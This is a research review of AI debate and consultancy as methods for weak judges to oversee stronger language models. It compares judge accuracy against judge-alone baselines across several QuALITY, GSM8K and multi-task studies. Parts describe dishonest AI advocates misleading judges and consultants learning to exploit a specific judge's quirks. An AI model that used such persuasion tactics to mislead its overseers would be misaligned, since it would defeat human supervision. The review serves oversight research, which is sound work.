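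Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being correct after hearing the case for A, and gives B 70% after hearing the case for B. The second judgment leaves 30% for A, so A averages 55% and becomes the final answer. If the two consultancies were scored separately, the judge would have accepted both consultants and been right once. Averaging cancels out the judge's general tendency to agree, leaving only the difference in how convincing the two cases were.

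Double consultancy instead puts both pairs of speeches, still written separately, into one transcript, and the judge gives a single verdict.

| Protocol | What it adds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A separate judgment of the other side's case | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases in one transcript | 75% |
| Debate | Sight of the opponent's speech, and training against an opponent | 77% |

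Debate leads single consultancy, the usual baseline, by 9 points, and double consultancy closes 7 points of that gap. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge hearing both sides. The exchange between the debaters, which double consultancy lacks, can account for at most 2 points.

Even those 2 points may come from how the models were trained rather than from rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for a one-turn debate, which leaves no room for rebuttal, and judges were as accurate as in the two-turn version. To the judge, a one-turn debate looks identical to a one-turn double consultancy, and judges were equally accurate in the two formats at the start of training. By halfway through, they were more accurate with the models trained to debate than with those trained as consultants, and the difference was significant except in comparison with the final consultant.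 Training against an opponent apparently taught the models to write more useful speeches. This doesn't fit well with the original theory of Irving and colleagues, who expected debate to work because an opponent can refute lies.

The training used a form of direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model pairs of its own outputs and makes the better one more likely. The model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the judge's confidence at the end of the debate determined which counted as better. The judge did not know the right answer, so the training rewarded speeches that helped win the debate, whether or not they were true. During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 points (p < 10⁻⁶).

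The consultants became more persuasive too, convincing the judge 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end, but the judge became no more accurate. The way the models used quotes may explain why. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before this training. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this trend was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. Debaters that did well with the judge they trained against also did well with GPT-4o, which they had not trained against (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they seem to have learned to exploit the quirks of the judge they trained against.

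Debate's small lead over double consultancy came mostly from questions where the debater preferred the wrong answer. The researchers asked an early version of the debater which answer it would rather defend, and it picked the right one 66% of the time. On those questions, debate scored 82.5% and double consultancy 82.2%. On the rest, debate led by 65.7% to 62.0%. A supervisor most needs help on the questions the debater gets wrong, so the lead may matter more than its average size suggests.

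Arnesen and colleagues give no judge-alone figure. A reasonable guess would be 50% for human judges and invented stories, but the judge here was a language model. Michael and colleagues had warned that GPT-4 had probably seen these stories in training, since they are in the public domain. We don't know how much of the 77% the judge could have achieved without reading any speeches.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

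Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, so adding better baselines is not enough. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right side on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would beat most oversight protocols with a weak judge while providing no oversight. They also criticize the judge-alone baseline, because a debate can beat it just by showing the judge parts of a hidden text. Assigned consultancy avoids that problem, but they find it hardly surprising that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

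They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that instead. The two come from different sessions, so they don't have to add up to 100%. If p(true) is 80% and p(false) is 60%, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, the judge fully believes whichever answer the model argues for, so the difference is zero and the model has no incentive to be honest. For the judge alone, the two probabilities do add up to 100%, and the measure reflects how strongly the judge already favours the true answer.

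Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the stronger models were two versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The judge saw the whole problem, but the Claude models sometimes had a calculator as well. For the reported results, the researchers replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors and cannot become infinite. The formula they give then simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), and it can be converted into a more familiar quantity:

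average probability on the right answer = 50% + (agent score difference / 4) × 100%

This is the average over sessions in which the model argues for each answer equally often. The last column below shows the published scores after the conversion.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 81% |
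| Assigned consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

Debate leads consultancy by about 26 points here but leads the judge alone by only about 4. Nearly all of its lead over consultancy comes from consultants making judges do worse than they did alone.

The conversion also shows that, in its Brier form, the new measure ranks protocols exactly as they would rank under the even odds used in assigned consultancy. It gives equal weight to honest and dishonest advocacy, which is the assumption that critics of the baseline object to. That is defensible for a measure of incentives, because a developer wants to know what the model would gain by lying even if it rarely lies now. But the judge-alone result is the most informative part of the experiment, and it would have been just as striking if reported as plain accuracy.

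Consultancy did far worse than the protocol in which the judge read one argument and asked nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the instructions they gave the models may partly explain the result. They told consultants that correctness did not matter and that their sole goal was to convince the judge, while the models in the one-argument protocol received the debaters' less blunt instructions. The experiment also used only one small judge model and 100 questions, so it is stronger evidence that consultancy can do far worse than the judge alone than that debate reliably does better.

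## The judge alone when the evidence is hidden

The judge-alone condition is useful even when the judge can't see the source text. Someone who hasn't read a story should be right about half the time, but unaided judges have scored anywhere from 40% to 60%. The difference affects how much of a judge's accuracy after a debate can be credited to the debate.

### Why the floor is not 50%

Sometimes a judge can guess the answer from the options alone. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of how well models handle long texts, includes a QuALITY question about why a character called Syme accepted a mission with a man called Tate. One option is that Syme expected to collect a reward along the way, and another is that he respected Tate. Someone who hasn't read the story might correctly choose the reward, because that motive is common in adventure stories. If such guesses are right 60% of the time and judges reach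 88% accuracy with a debate, the debate has added 28 points. Measuring from 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, would also credit the debate with 10 points that came from the wording of the options.

A judge who goes by plausibility could also do worse than random guessing, because the wrong option is usually tempting.

A model judge may also remember the story from its training. *NovelQA* (2024) tested GPT-4 on questions about novels without giving it the text. GPT-4 answered 60.94% correctly when the questions were multiple-choice and 34.30% when it had to write the answer itself. The second figure is stronger evidence of memory, because GPT-4 had no options to guess from.

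Memorisation varies by both book and model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives a memorisation rate of 37% for *A Game of Thrones* in Llama 3 70B, but under 1% for the same book in a DeepSeek model of similar size. The same Llama model scored only 0.4% on another novel, *A Perfectly Good Family*. *Speak, Memory* (2023) links memorisation to a book's popularity on the web, and warns that mere familiarity with a book is enough to contaminate a test. QuALITY's science-fiction stories are freely available online but not well known, so researchers can only find out whether a judge remembers them by testing it on the actual questions. A score near 50% suggests that it doesn't, but can't rule out a faint memory that only a quotation from the story would trigger.

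Position bias is harder to see in the score. If researchers show each question in both orders, a judge who always picks option A scores 50%, regardless of what the judge knows. When Khan and colleagues tried to measure the confidence of the base version of GPT-4 (the model before any training to follow instructions), it chose A every time. They therefore ran each model judgement twice, with the options swapped the second time. A verdict that changes with the order reveals the bias. Confidence is a poor guide to it, since GPT-4 Turbo sometimes reversed its answer while remaining more than 98% confident.

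### Judges who could read part of the story

Two early studies let judges see the story, but not for long enough to read it all. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the whole story open. At an ordinary pace of 250 words a minute, they could read about 375 of the about 5,000 words in a typical story, or 7.5%, though they could also skim or jump to a highlighted excerpt.

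Each worker saw a given question in at most one of three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' excerpts, or the story with excerpts and arguments. The story-alone condition is the closest to a judge-alone baseline. The researchers published accuracies split by why they had picked the wrong option.

| Who found the wrong option tempting | Story alone | With excerpts | With excerpts and arguments |
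|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The excerpts by themselves raised judges' accuracy by 4 to 10 points compared with the story alone, and adding the arguments reduced that gain by 2 to 5 points. Judges with the full debate package still did 1 to 5 points better than judges with the story alone, which would have looked like a small success for debate without the excerpts-only condition. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect, which is reasonable given the small differences.

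A survey of the workers is consistent with this interpretation. Those who said they read the excerpts were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy. Of 91 respondents, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, in some cases after finding them too misleading.

The arguments in that study didn't answer each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of rebuttals. They also recruited better judges, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot, and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. That is enough to read about a quarter of a story. Judges could abstain, and the researchers varied the payments so that abstaining paid off below either 60% or 75% confidence. These are the results after the rebuttals:

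| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60%, excerpts only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstain below 60%, excerpts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Abstain below 75%, excerpts only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Abstain below 75%, excerpts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was significant. Excluding abstentions, judges with arguments were right 78% of the time under the looser rule, and judges without them were right 81% of the time. Under the stricter rule, both groups were right 83% of the time. Poor writing is unlikely to explain why the arguments made no significant difference, because the researchers rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average, and 85% to 90% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

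This second study had no story-only condition, because the first had already found that excerpts help. It therefore measures what arguments add to excerpts rather than what a debate adds to an unaided judge. The judges also had the story open and could look for the relevant passage when they doubted an argument, which left the argument less to contribute.

### Hiding the whole story

Khan and colleagues never showed their judges the story, so the judges depended entirely on what the debaters or consultants told them.

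The questions again came from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) and were written by people who had read the whole text. Readers with limited time could answer only about half of them. Khan and colleagues kept only the hard questions, much as Michael and colleagues had, and required every reader with unlimited time to agree that the question was answerable and unambiguous. They used only science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that human judges were unlikely to know them.

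The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. For each speech, the model wrote 16 versions, and another copy without access to the story picked the most persuasive. As in Michael and colleagues' study, the transcript marked which quotations were genuine. Relabelling one side's genuine quotations as unverified did not change the model judges' accuracy until the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions to stress the difference between verified and unverified quotations.

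They also capped transcripts in both protocols at 900 words over three rounds, allowing the consultant up to 300 words per turn and each debater up to 150.

The researchers selected the 21 human judges for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. They did not select for accuracy on the hard questions, because a supervisor without an answer key couldn't do so. The human figures below combine sessions in which judges could ask questions with sessions in which they only read a finished transcript. Debate beat consultancy in both kinds of session (p = 0.048 and p = 0.001), and asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate.

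| | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 48% |
| Assigned consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full-information judge | 89% (other readers) | 92.5% |
| Gap recovered by consultancy | 62% | 13% |
| Gap recovered by debate | 97% | 62% |

For the model judge, the unrounded debate score is 75.6%, so debate recovered (75.6 − 48)/(92.5 − 48), or 62% of the gap. Khan and colleagues found a similar figure, about 60%, on a larger set of 400 questions. The judge-alone score of 48% is no evidence that the model remembered the stories. But it comes from only 47 questions, so its 95% range is about 34% to 62%.

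For people, the calculation gives (88 − 60)/(89 − 60), or 97%, which overstates how close reading a debate comes to reading the story. The 89% is the accuracy of QuALITY's own annotators on the hard part of the dataset, not of these judges on these questions. The leaderboard run by NYU MLL, the New York University group behind QuALITY, lists it as 89.1%. Those annotators chose among four options rather than two. Khan and colleagues also dropped any question that a reader with unlimited time had got wrong, and they expect the true ceiling to be higher. With a ceiling of 100%, debate would have recovered 28/40, or 70%, and consultancy 18/40, or 45%.

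Even so, this is strong evidence that debate can help. These judges did much better with debate than alone, unlike the human judges in the studies by Parrish and colleagues. Both human and model judges also scored higher with consultancy than alone, so debate's lead over consultancy did not depend on consultancy making judges worse.

### Where the human baseline came from

The 60% is the least certain number in the table. Khan and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on 47 questions, collecting 953 judgements over four weeks from 20 December 2023. They measured the judge-alone score in a separate experiment that began on 10 January 2024, with 480 judgements on 24 other questions. Only 200 questions in the dataset were suitable for the human experiments, and no judge could see two questions about the same story, because people remember what they have read.

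If the 480 judgements were independent, the 95% range around 60% would be about 4 points either way. But about 20 people answered each question, and the wording of the options probably pushed many of them towards the same guess. At the extreme, if everyone made the same guess on each question, there would be only 24 observations, and the range would widen to 20 points either way. Treating the other experiment equally cautiously, the uplift from debate is 28 points, give or take 22, and the uplift from consultancy is 18 points, give or take 23. The true uncertainty lies between these extremes. Even in the most pessimistic calculation, the range for debate's benefit to people excludes zero, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The range for consultancy includes zero in that calculation, so consultancy might not help.

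The 24 questions could also have been easier or harder to guess than the 47. The pilot experiments, which used other batches of questions, provide some indirect reassurance. Human accuracy with GPT-4 debaters stayed between 86% and 92% across the pilots and the main experiment, even though the researchers kept changing the prompts and word limits. This suggests that the batches were about equally hard to debate, but they might still have differed in how easy the options were to guess, which depends on the wording and has little to do with the story.

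Human judges showed more position bias when working alone than in any other condition, as one would expect of people who are mostly guessing. The researchers randomised the order of the options, so the bias should have added noise to the 60% rather than pushed it up or down.

Michael and colleagues' judges nearly all began close to 50% on questions from the same dataset, but the apparent conflict may come from how the judges answered. Those judges stated a probability, whereas Khan and colleagues' interface did not accept 50%, so judges had to lean one way or the other. Someone who says "about 50%" may still have a weak hunch, which a forced choice would reveal. If Michael and colleagues' judges could also have guessed 60% correctly, human debate in that study added about 24 points rather than 34.

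Khan and colleagues could have avoided most of this uncertainty by asking every judge for a guess before showing the transcript, as Carro and colleagues later did. But people who have committed to an answer may be slower to change it.

### A small replication

Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* ran Khan and colleagues' published code on 40 questions for about $60. It used GPT-4 Turbo for every role and skipped the step of choosing the most persuasive of several speeches.

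| Condition | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 16 | 40% |
| Consultant defends the wrong answer | 13 | 32.5% |
| Consultant defends the right answer | 39 | 97.5% |
| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 | 75% |
| Full-information judge | 34 | 85% |

The two consultancy scores average 65%, though Fleming's post gives 57.5%, which doesn't match its own counts. Debate's uplift is 42.5 points, with a 95% range of about 19 points either way, so the replication clearly supports the finding that debate beats the judge alone.

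The size of debate's benefit depends on how one interprets the unaided judge's score of 40%. Random guessing on 40 questions would produce a score that low or lower about one time in eight, so it may be bad luck. It may also be a result of the question filter, which favours tempting wrong answers. Either way, a supervisor who knew that the unaided judge did worse than chance could guess at random instead, and debate adds 32.5 points over that. The share of the gap recovered, 42.5/45 or 94%, is high both because the unaided judge scored so low and because the judge with the story got only one more question right than the judge with the debate.

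### More persuasive debaters and consultants

To work with future models, debate should still work when the debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this with 20 debaters of varying strength, which they built from four models by changing the number of draft speeches and sometimes adding a round of criticism and revision. The debaters competed on 291 questions and received Elo ratings, a chess measure that estimates skill from wins and losses. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

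Judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were stronger. Stronger debaters were better at defending both right and wrong answers, but the improvement was greater for right ones. The trend also held for two weaker judges. Human judges in a smaller test were less accurate with weaker debaters than with GPT-4 Turbo.

With consultants the trend reversed, and the more persuasive they were, the less accurate the judge became. Part of this is simple arithmetic. Let a be the judge's accuracy when the consultant is right, and b when the consultant is wrong. The consultant wins whenever the judge accepts its answer, so

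win rate W = (a + 1 − b)/2

accuracy = (a + b)/2 = a + ½ − W

If the judge already accepts nearly every consultant who argues for the right answer, that acceptance rate can hardly rise, so each further point of win rate lowers accuracy by about a point. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, below the 60% that people scored alone, so a sufficiently persuasive consultant would be worse than no consultant.

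No such rule applies to debate, where two copies of a model argue against each other and only one can win. Greater skill could in principle help either the right side or the wrong one, so the finding that it helped the right side is more informative than the decline in consultancy.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar pattern with smaller open models on QuALITY. They gave debaters written strategies, discarded the less successful half in each generation and had a model write variations on the rest. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model and 10 questions, strategies that won more debates led to more accurate judgements (a correlation of 0.89). The pool included strategies the researchers had deliberately kept bad, which probably strengthened the correlation. The result compares strategies with one another, not with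 an unaided judge.

The trend may not hold for stronger models. The debaters in Khan and colleagues' study were commercial models trained to be helpful and honest, and they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A concession reveals the right answer to the judge and inflates accuracy. The researchers made concessions rarer by rewriting their prompts and using tempting wrong answers, but they doubt whether the results would carry over to deceptive models. The trend was also weaker when the judge and the model that picked the speeches were different.

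### Argument or evidence

A debate about a hidden story both presents reasoning and reveals parts of the text. To separate the two, Khan and colleagues ran three versions of debate and consultancy with GPT-4 Turbo in every role: quotations only, arguments only, and both together, as in the main experiments.

In both protocols, the judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy, apparently because free prose made it easier for the dishonest side to mislead. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read, so the method could have produced higher scores than the main ones reported.

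This is the same pattern that Parrish and colleagues found with human writers and human judges: excerpts helped, and arguments on top of them did not. Other evidence points the same way:

- In a survey of Khan and colleagues' human judges, 81% said that they relied mostly on quotations.
- In 67% of mistaken debate verdicts by people, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly.
- Model judges did best after only one or two rounds, so the later exchanges added nothing.
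- *L-Eval* found that most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs from the text.

Argument mattered in some cases. In 26% of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater had not adequately answered its opponent. Quotations could not easily prove the right answer in 26% as well, though the two groups may overlap. When quotations can't easily prove the answer, a judge needs someone to explain what the story implies.

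Even when quotations alone are enough for the judge, competition between the debaters may be what brings the decisive passage to light. In the quotations-only debate, each side was still trying to find passages that would defeat the other, as in the hidden-pixel game that Irving and colleagues devised. When people judged consultancies wrongly, the most common cause, present in 74% of cases, was that they could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

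To measure how much the rivalry contributes, researchers would need another baseline in which the judge reads excerpts chosen by a model with no side to defend, up to the same number of words. In both Parrish and colleagues' and Khan and colleagues' experiments, the people or models choosing the excerpts had an answer to promote. If neutral excerpts did as well as a debate, the uplift of 28 points would come from searching the text, not from the rivalry. Neutral excerpts would have one weakness as a method of supervision, since a dishonest model could leave out the decisive passage and no opponent would supply it.

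Kenton and colleagues' tasks with a hidden article leave the same question open, since their debaters also quote the text. When Khan and colleagues tried debate on tasks where the judge could see everything, debate generally did not improve on the judge's unaided answers, as we would expect if most of its benefit with a hidden article came from revealing the text.

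## The judge alone when nothing is hidden

If the judge can see everything the debaters see, a debate can help only by making the judge notice a mistake or learn something new, not by revealing parts of a text. The models researchers tested in 2023 and 2024 rarely managed this. On questions with nothing hidden, debate usually beat assigned consultancy but gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone. *When does debate help a weak judge* later found gains on code and logic when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

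Kenton and colleagues (2024) include a consultancy transcript that illustrates why the judge-alone baseline matters when nothing is hidden from the judge. The question is when an AI first beat a professional at Go. The consultant has to defend 1996, and the official answer is 2016. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, asks which program won and against whom. The consultant eventually names a program called Handtalk but no opponent, and the judge picks 2016. The judge had probably learned about the famous 2016 match in training and might have given the same answer without a consultant, so the transcript doesn't show whether the questioning helped.

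### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and turned them into choices between two answers.

| Task | Questions | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science-fiction stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA with explanations | Very hard science questions | An expert's explanation |
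| GPQA | Very hard science questions | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | Nothing |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | Nothing |
| MMMU | College questions with images | Nothing |

The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debates lasted three rounds. Both sides wrote at the same time, using at most 150 words per turn. For each speech, a debater wrote four drafts, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. The four judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was the only judge for MMMU. In the main experiments, judges gave their verdict without writing out their reasoning first.

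The choice of wrong answers probably helped the unaided judge. For most of the multiple-choice datasets, the researchers paired the right answer with a random wrong one, whereas Khan and colleagues had picked the most tempting one. A random wrong answer is often easy to rule out, so the judge makes fewer mistakes for a debate to correct.

In two tasks, the options also contain complete solutions. A GSM8K option is a short program, and a PrOntoQA option is a chain of reasoning. The researchers made the wrong chain by negating the statements in the correct one, changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa. A judge working alone on these tasks can already compare two worked solutions, so the debate only adds commentary on them.

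### Results judge by judge

Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. This may be partly because Kenton and colleagues told the consultants, but not the debaters, that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. Debate fared much less well when compared with the judge alone, and in their abstract Kenton and colleagues describe the results on tasks with nothing hidden as mixed.

| Judge | Five text tasks with nothing hidden | Three tasks with a hidden text |
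|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | More accurate alone | No more accurate with debate than alone |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate with debate (p = 0.037) | More accurate with debate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | More accurate with debate |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | More accurate alone | More accurate with debate |

The paper plots accuracies in charts, but gives one set of percentages that indicates how well the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did alone. When it answered the questions directly, it was right on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions. An unaided judge does the same task, so its judge-alone scores should be roughly the same. Judging debates between copies of itself lowered its accuracy on the text questions below about 84%.

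The p-values allow a rough estimate of the other differences. The five text tasks contain 640 questions. If debate changed 20% of GPT-3.5's answers, a two-sided p-value of 0.037 corresponds to a gain of nearly 4 points. If it changed 40%, the gain was about 5 points. On the same assumptions, the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was about 3 or 4 points. The two results are therefore fairly close, although only GPT-3.5's was statistically significant, and the study is too small to show that GPT-3.5 benefited more.

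Even GPT-3.5's gain may be due to chance. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges and the tests were independent, there would still be a 14% chance of at least one p-value of 0.037 or lower. The tests weren't fully independent, because the judges answered the same questions and read debates by the same model, but one such result out of four is still weak evidence that debate helped.

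Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges and conclude that debate had little or no benefit. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and they note that Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no capability gap to overcome. Setting Gemini 1.5 Pro aside makes sense, because debate is supposed to help a weaker judge supervise a stronger model. Setting Gemma 7B aside is harder to justify. If debate only works when the judge is nearly as capable as the debaters, it may fail in the situation for which Irving and colleagues proposed it.

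On the image task, the difference between debate and the judge alone was not significant (p = 0.11). With only 128 questions, that p-value would correspond to a difference of about 6 to 9 points, so the test could easily have missed a useful gain or a serious loss. The same model served as judge and debater. Kenton and colleagues report that consultancy was significantly worse than the other conditions on this task, although in an appendix they call its difference from debate less clear.

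When the researchers hid the text, three of the four judges did better with debate than alone, which extends Khan and colleagues' finding about stories to Wikipedia articles and scientific explanations. But every judge did better still when it could read the text itself. Even Gemma 7B did better with the whole text than with quotations selected by a much stronger model. These results favour letting a judge read the source when it can.

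### Earlier tests and the choice of baseline

Khan and colleagues tried debate without a hidden text before they settled on stories. They describe these attempts in an appendix and give advice about what to compare debate with.

| Difference between debaters and judge | Example | Baseline that Khan and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | GPT-4 Turbo debates, GPT-3.5 judges | The judge model alone, using examples or written reasoning |
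| Information | Only the debaters can read the text | Consultancy |
| None | GPT-4 Turbo in every role | The same model alone, using examples or written reasoning |

When nothing is hidden, this is a stricter standard than the one Kenton and colleagues used in their main comparison, where the unaided judge saw no examples and wrote no reasoning. The stricter standard is reasonable because a supervisor who could get better answers just by changing the judge's prompt would not need a debate. The advice is less demanding for hidden texts, where a protocol could beat consultancy without improving on the judge's own guess. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by also including the judge alone.

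Khan and colleagues first tested whether a model could improve its own answers by arguing both sides. GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten benchmarks, including MMLU. It did better with debate than without on TruthfulQA, but worse on the other nine.

The baseline was unusually strong because it was the best score on each benchmark from four ways of prompting GPT-4 alone. If debate and all four prompts were equally good, and only luck decided which came first, debate would win on about one benchmark in five. It would have about a 38% chance of winning on at most one out of ten. The number of defeats is therefore weak evidence that debate makes GPT-4 worse. It does suggest that debate had no large and general benefit, because such a benefit would have shown up even against the best of four prompts.

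GPT-4 alone already scored above 70% on all of these benchmarks, so Khan and colleagues wondered whether debate would help more on harder questions. They tried GPQA, where GPT-4 was right less than 40% of the time even with examples and written reasoning. They give no accuracy figures for this attempt, but their impression was that the debaters didn't know enough to build a persuasive case. Debate has the best chance of helping on questions that the debaters understand and the judge gets wrong alone, and there may be few of those when the models have similar abilities.

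Khan and colleagues also tested a capability gap by having GPT-4 debate and the weaker Claude 2 judge. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better when judging debates than when answering alone. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models. Kenton and colleagues in effect did this, with newer debaters and four judges, and found at most a small gain.

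### A replication with school mathematics

In *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (2024), Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa repeated part of Kenton and colleagues' experiment on 100 GSM8K problems. They generated a wrong answer with a supporting proof for each problem and held single-turn debates. The four judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The seven debaters ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

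Debate did not consistently beat the judge alone, and it beat consultancy only slightly. This agrees with the earlier result, in which debate beat the judge alone for only one of four judges, according to the summary in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*.

The replication is useful because it used different models and a different way of producing wrong answers, but it could not have ruled out a small benefit. With 100 questions and debates that change 20% of a judge's answers, the 95% range for a single comparison is nearly 9 points either way. In many of the pairings, the debaters were also no more capable than the judge. GPT-4o, for example, is much better at mathematics than Llama 2 7B, so there is little reason to expect it to judge more accurately after reading a debate between Llama 2 7B debaters.

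More persuasive debaters didn't make judges more accurate either. Kenton and colleagues had found much the same with five debaters and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts on tasks with a hidden text, but made much less difference on text tasks with nothing hidden.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, every debater did better when defending the right answer. This may not support Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because the judge was right about 84% of the time by itself and would have favoured the right side even if both debaters had written nonsense. Debaters can therefore have this advantage even when debate doesn't make the judge more accurate.

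Panickssery and colleagues also found some evidence that judges are biased towards related models. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger Llama 2 13B. Such a bias can distort rankings of debaters, but it can't explain why debate gives no uplift when both debaters are copies of the same model.

Debate did somewhat better in the same three researchers' 2025 experiment on GSM8K, described earlier, where it led the judge alone by about 4 points. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for wrong solutions with conceptual mistakes rather than arithmetic slips, and this time the reward for honesty was greater when debaters were more persuasive. With one judge and 100 questions, a lead of that size is compatible with the earlier null result.

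### Why debate did not add more

Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges lacked practice. Developers usually choose training methods by how well models answer benchmark questions, and users mostly ask questions too, so models have had far more practice answering questions than judging debates. One sign is that the judges' preference for an answer based on its position was stronger in debates than in the other conditions. Such a bias can make an otherwise helpful transcript harmful. If a judge is right 84% of the time alone but simply picks the first answer in one debate out of ten, it will be right in half of those debates, and its overall accuracy will fall by 3.4 points unless the debates improve its accuracy in the others.

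Kenton and colleagues gave their judges six worked examples and found no consistent improvement, which suggests that lack of practice isn't the whole problem. Gemma 7B failed to give valid answers to debates on three of the tasks, apparently because the examples made the prompt too long. Khan and colleagues had more success with debates about hidden stories, where two to four examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by up to 6 points but didn't help GPT-3.5 Turbo.

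Khan and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 examples from human debates. It became about as accurate as an untrained Claude 2.1 when they trained it to give only the correct answer, but got worse when they trained it to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Practice can therefore improve a judge, but these gains all came from debates in which the judge needed quotations from a hidden text, and neither study trained judges for questions with nothing hidden. A fair test would also train the unaided judge on the same questions, because otherwise the uplift would include the benefit of training.

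The judges' gains on hidden texts are also a reason to doubt that they were simply unable to handle debates, since three of the four could use a transcript when it contained new evidence. They may have had more trouble deciding which of two chains of reasoning was sound, a skill close to the one they would have needed to solve the problem alone.

Kenton and colleagues' analysis of 24 mistaken verdicts fits this explanation, at least for logic puzzles. In 11 of the 12 puzzle debates, the judge made its own logical error, and in the other, the honest debater argued poorly. The 12 mistakes on TruthfulQA were more varied. Six involved ambiguous questions. Of the rest, two involved poor arguments by the honest debater, one a logical error by the judge, and one a dispute that was impossible to settle without outside facts. In the last two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus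 on only part of the question.

All 24 mistakes came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge. The analysis doesn't include what this judge would have answered alone, so it doesn't show which mistakes the judge would have made anyway and which it made because the dishonest debater misled it. Only the second kind can explain why this judge did worse with debate.

As noted earlier, writing out their reasoning did not make the judges more accurate, even though it might be expected to reduce logical errors. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges who reason for themselves pay less attention to the debaters' reasoning, which may be better than their own. This would be a serious problem for debate, because judges need to check the arguments to avoid being easily misled, but checking them makes judges rely on their own limited ability.

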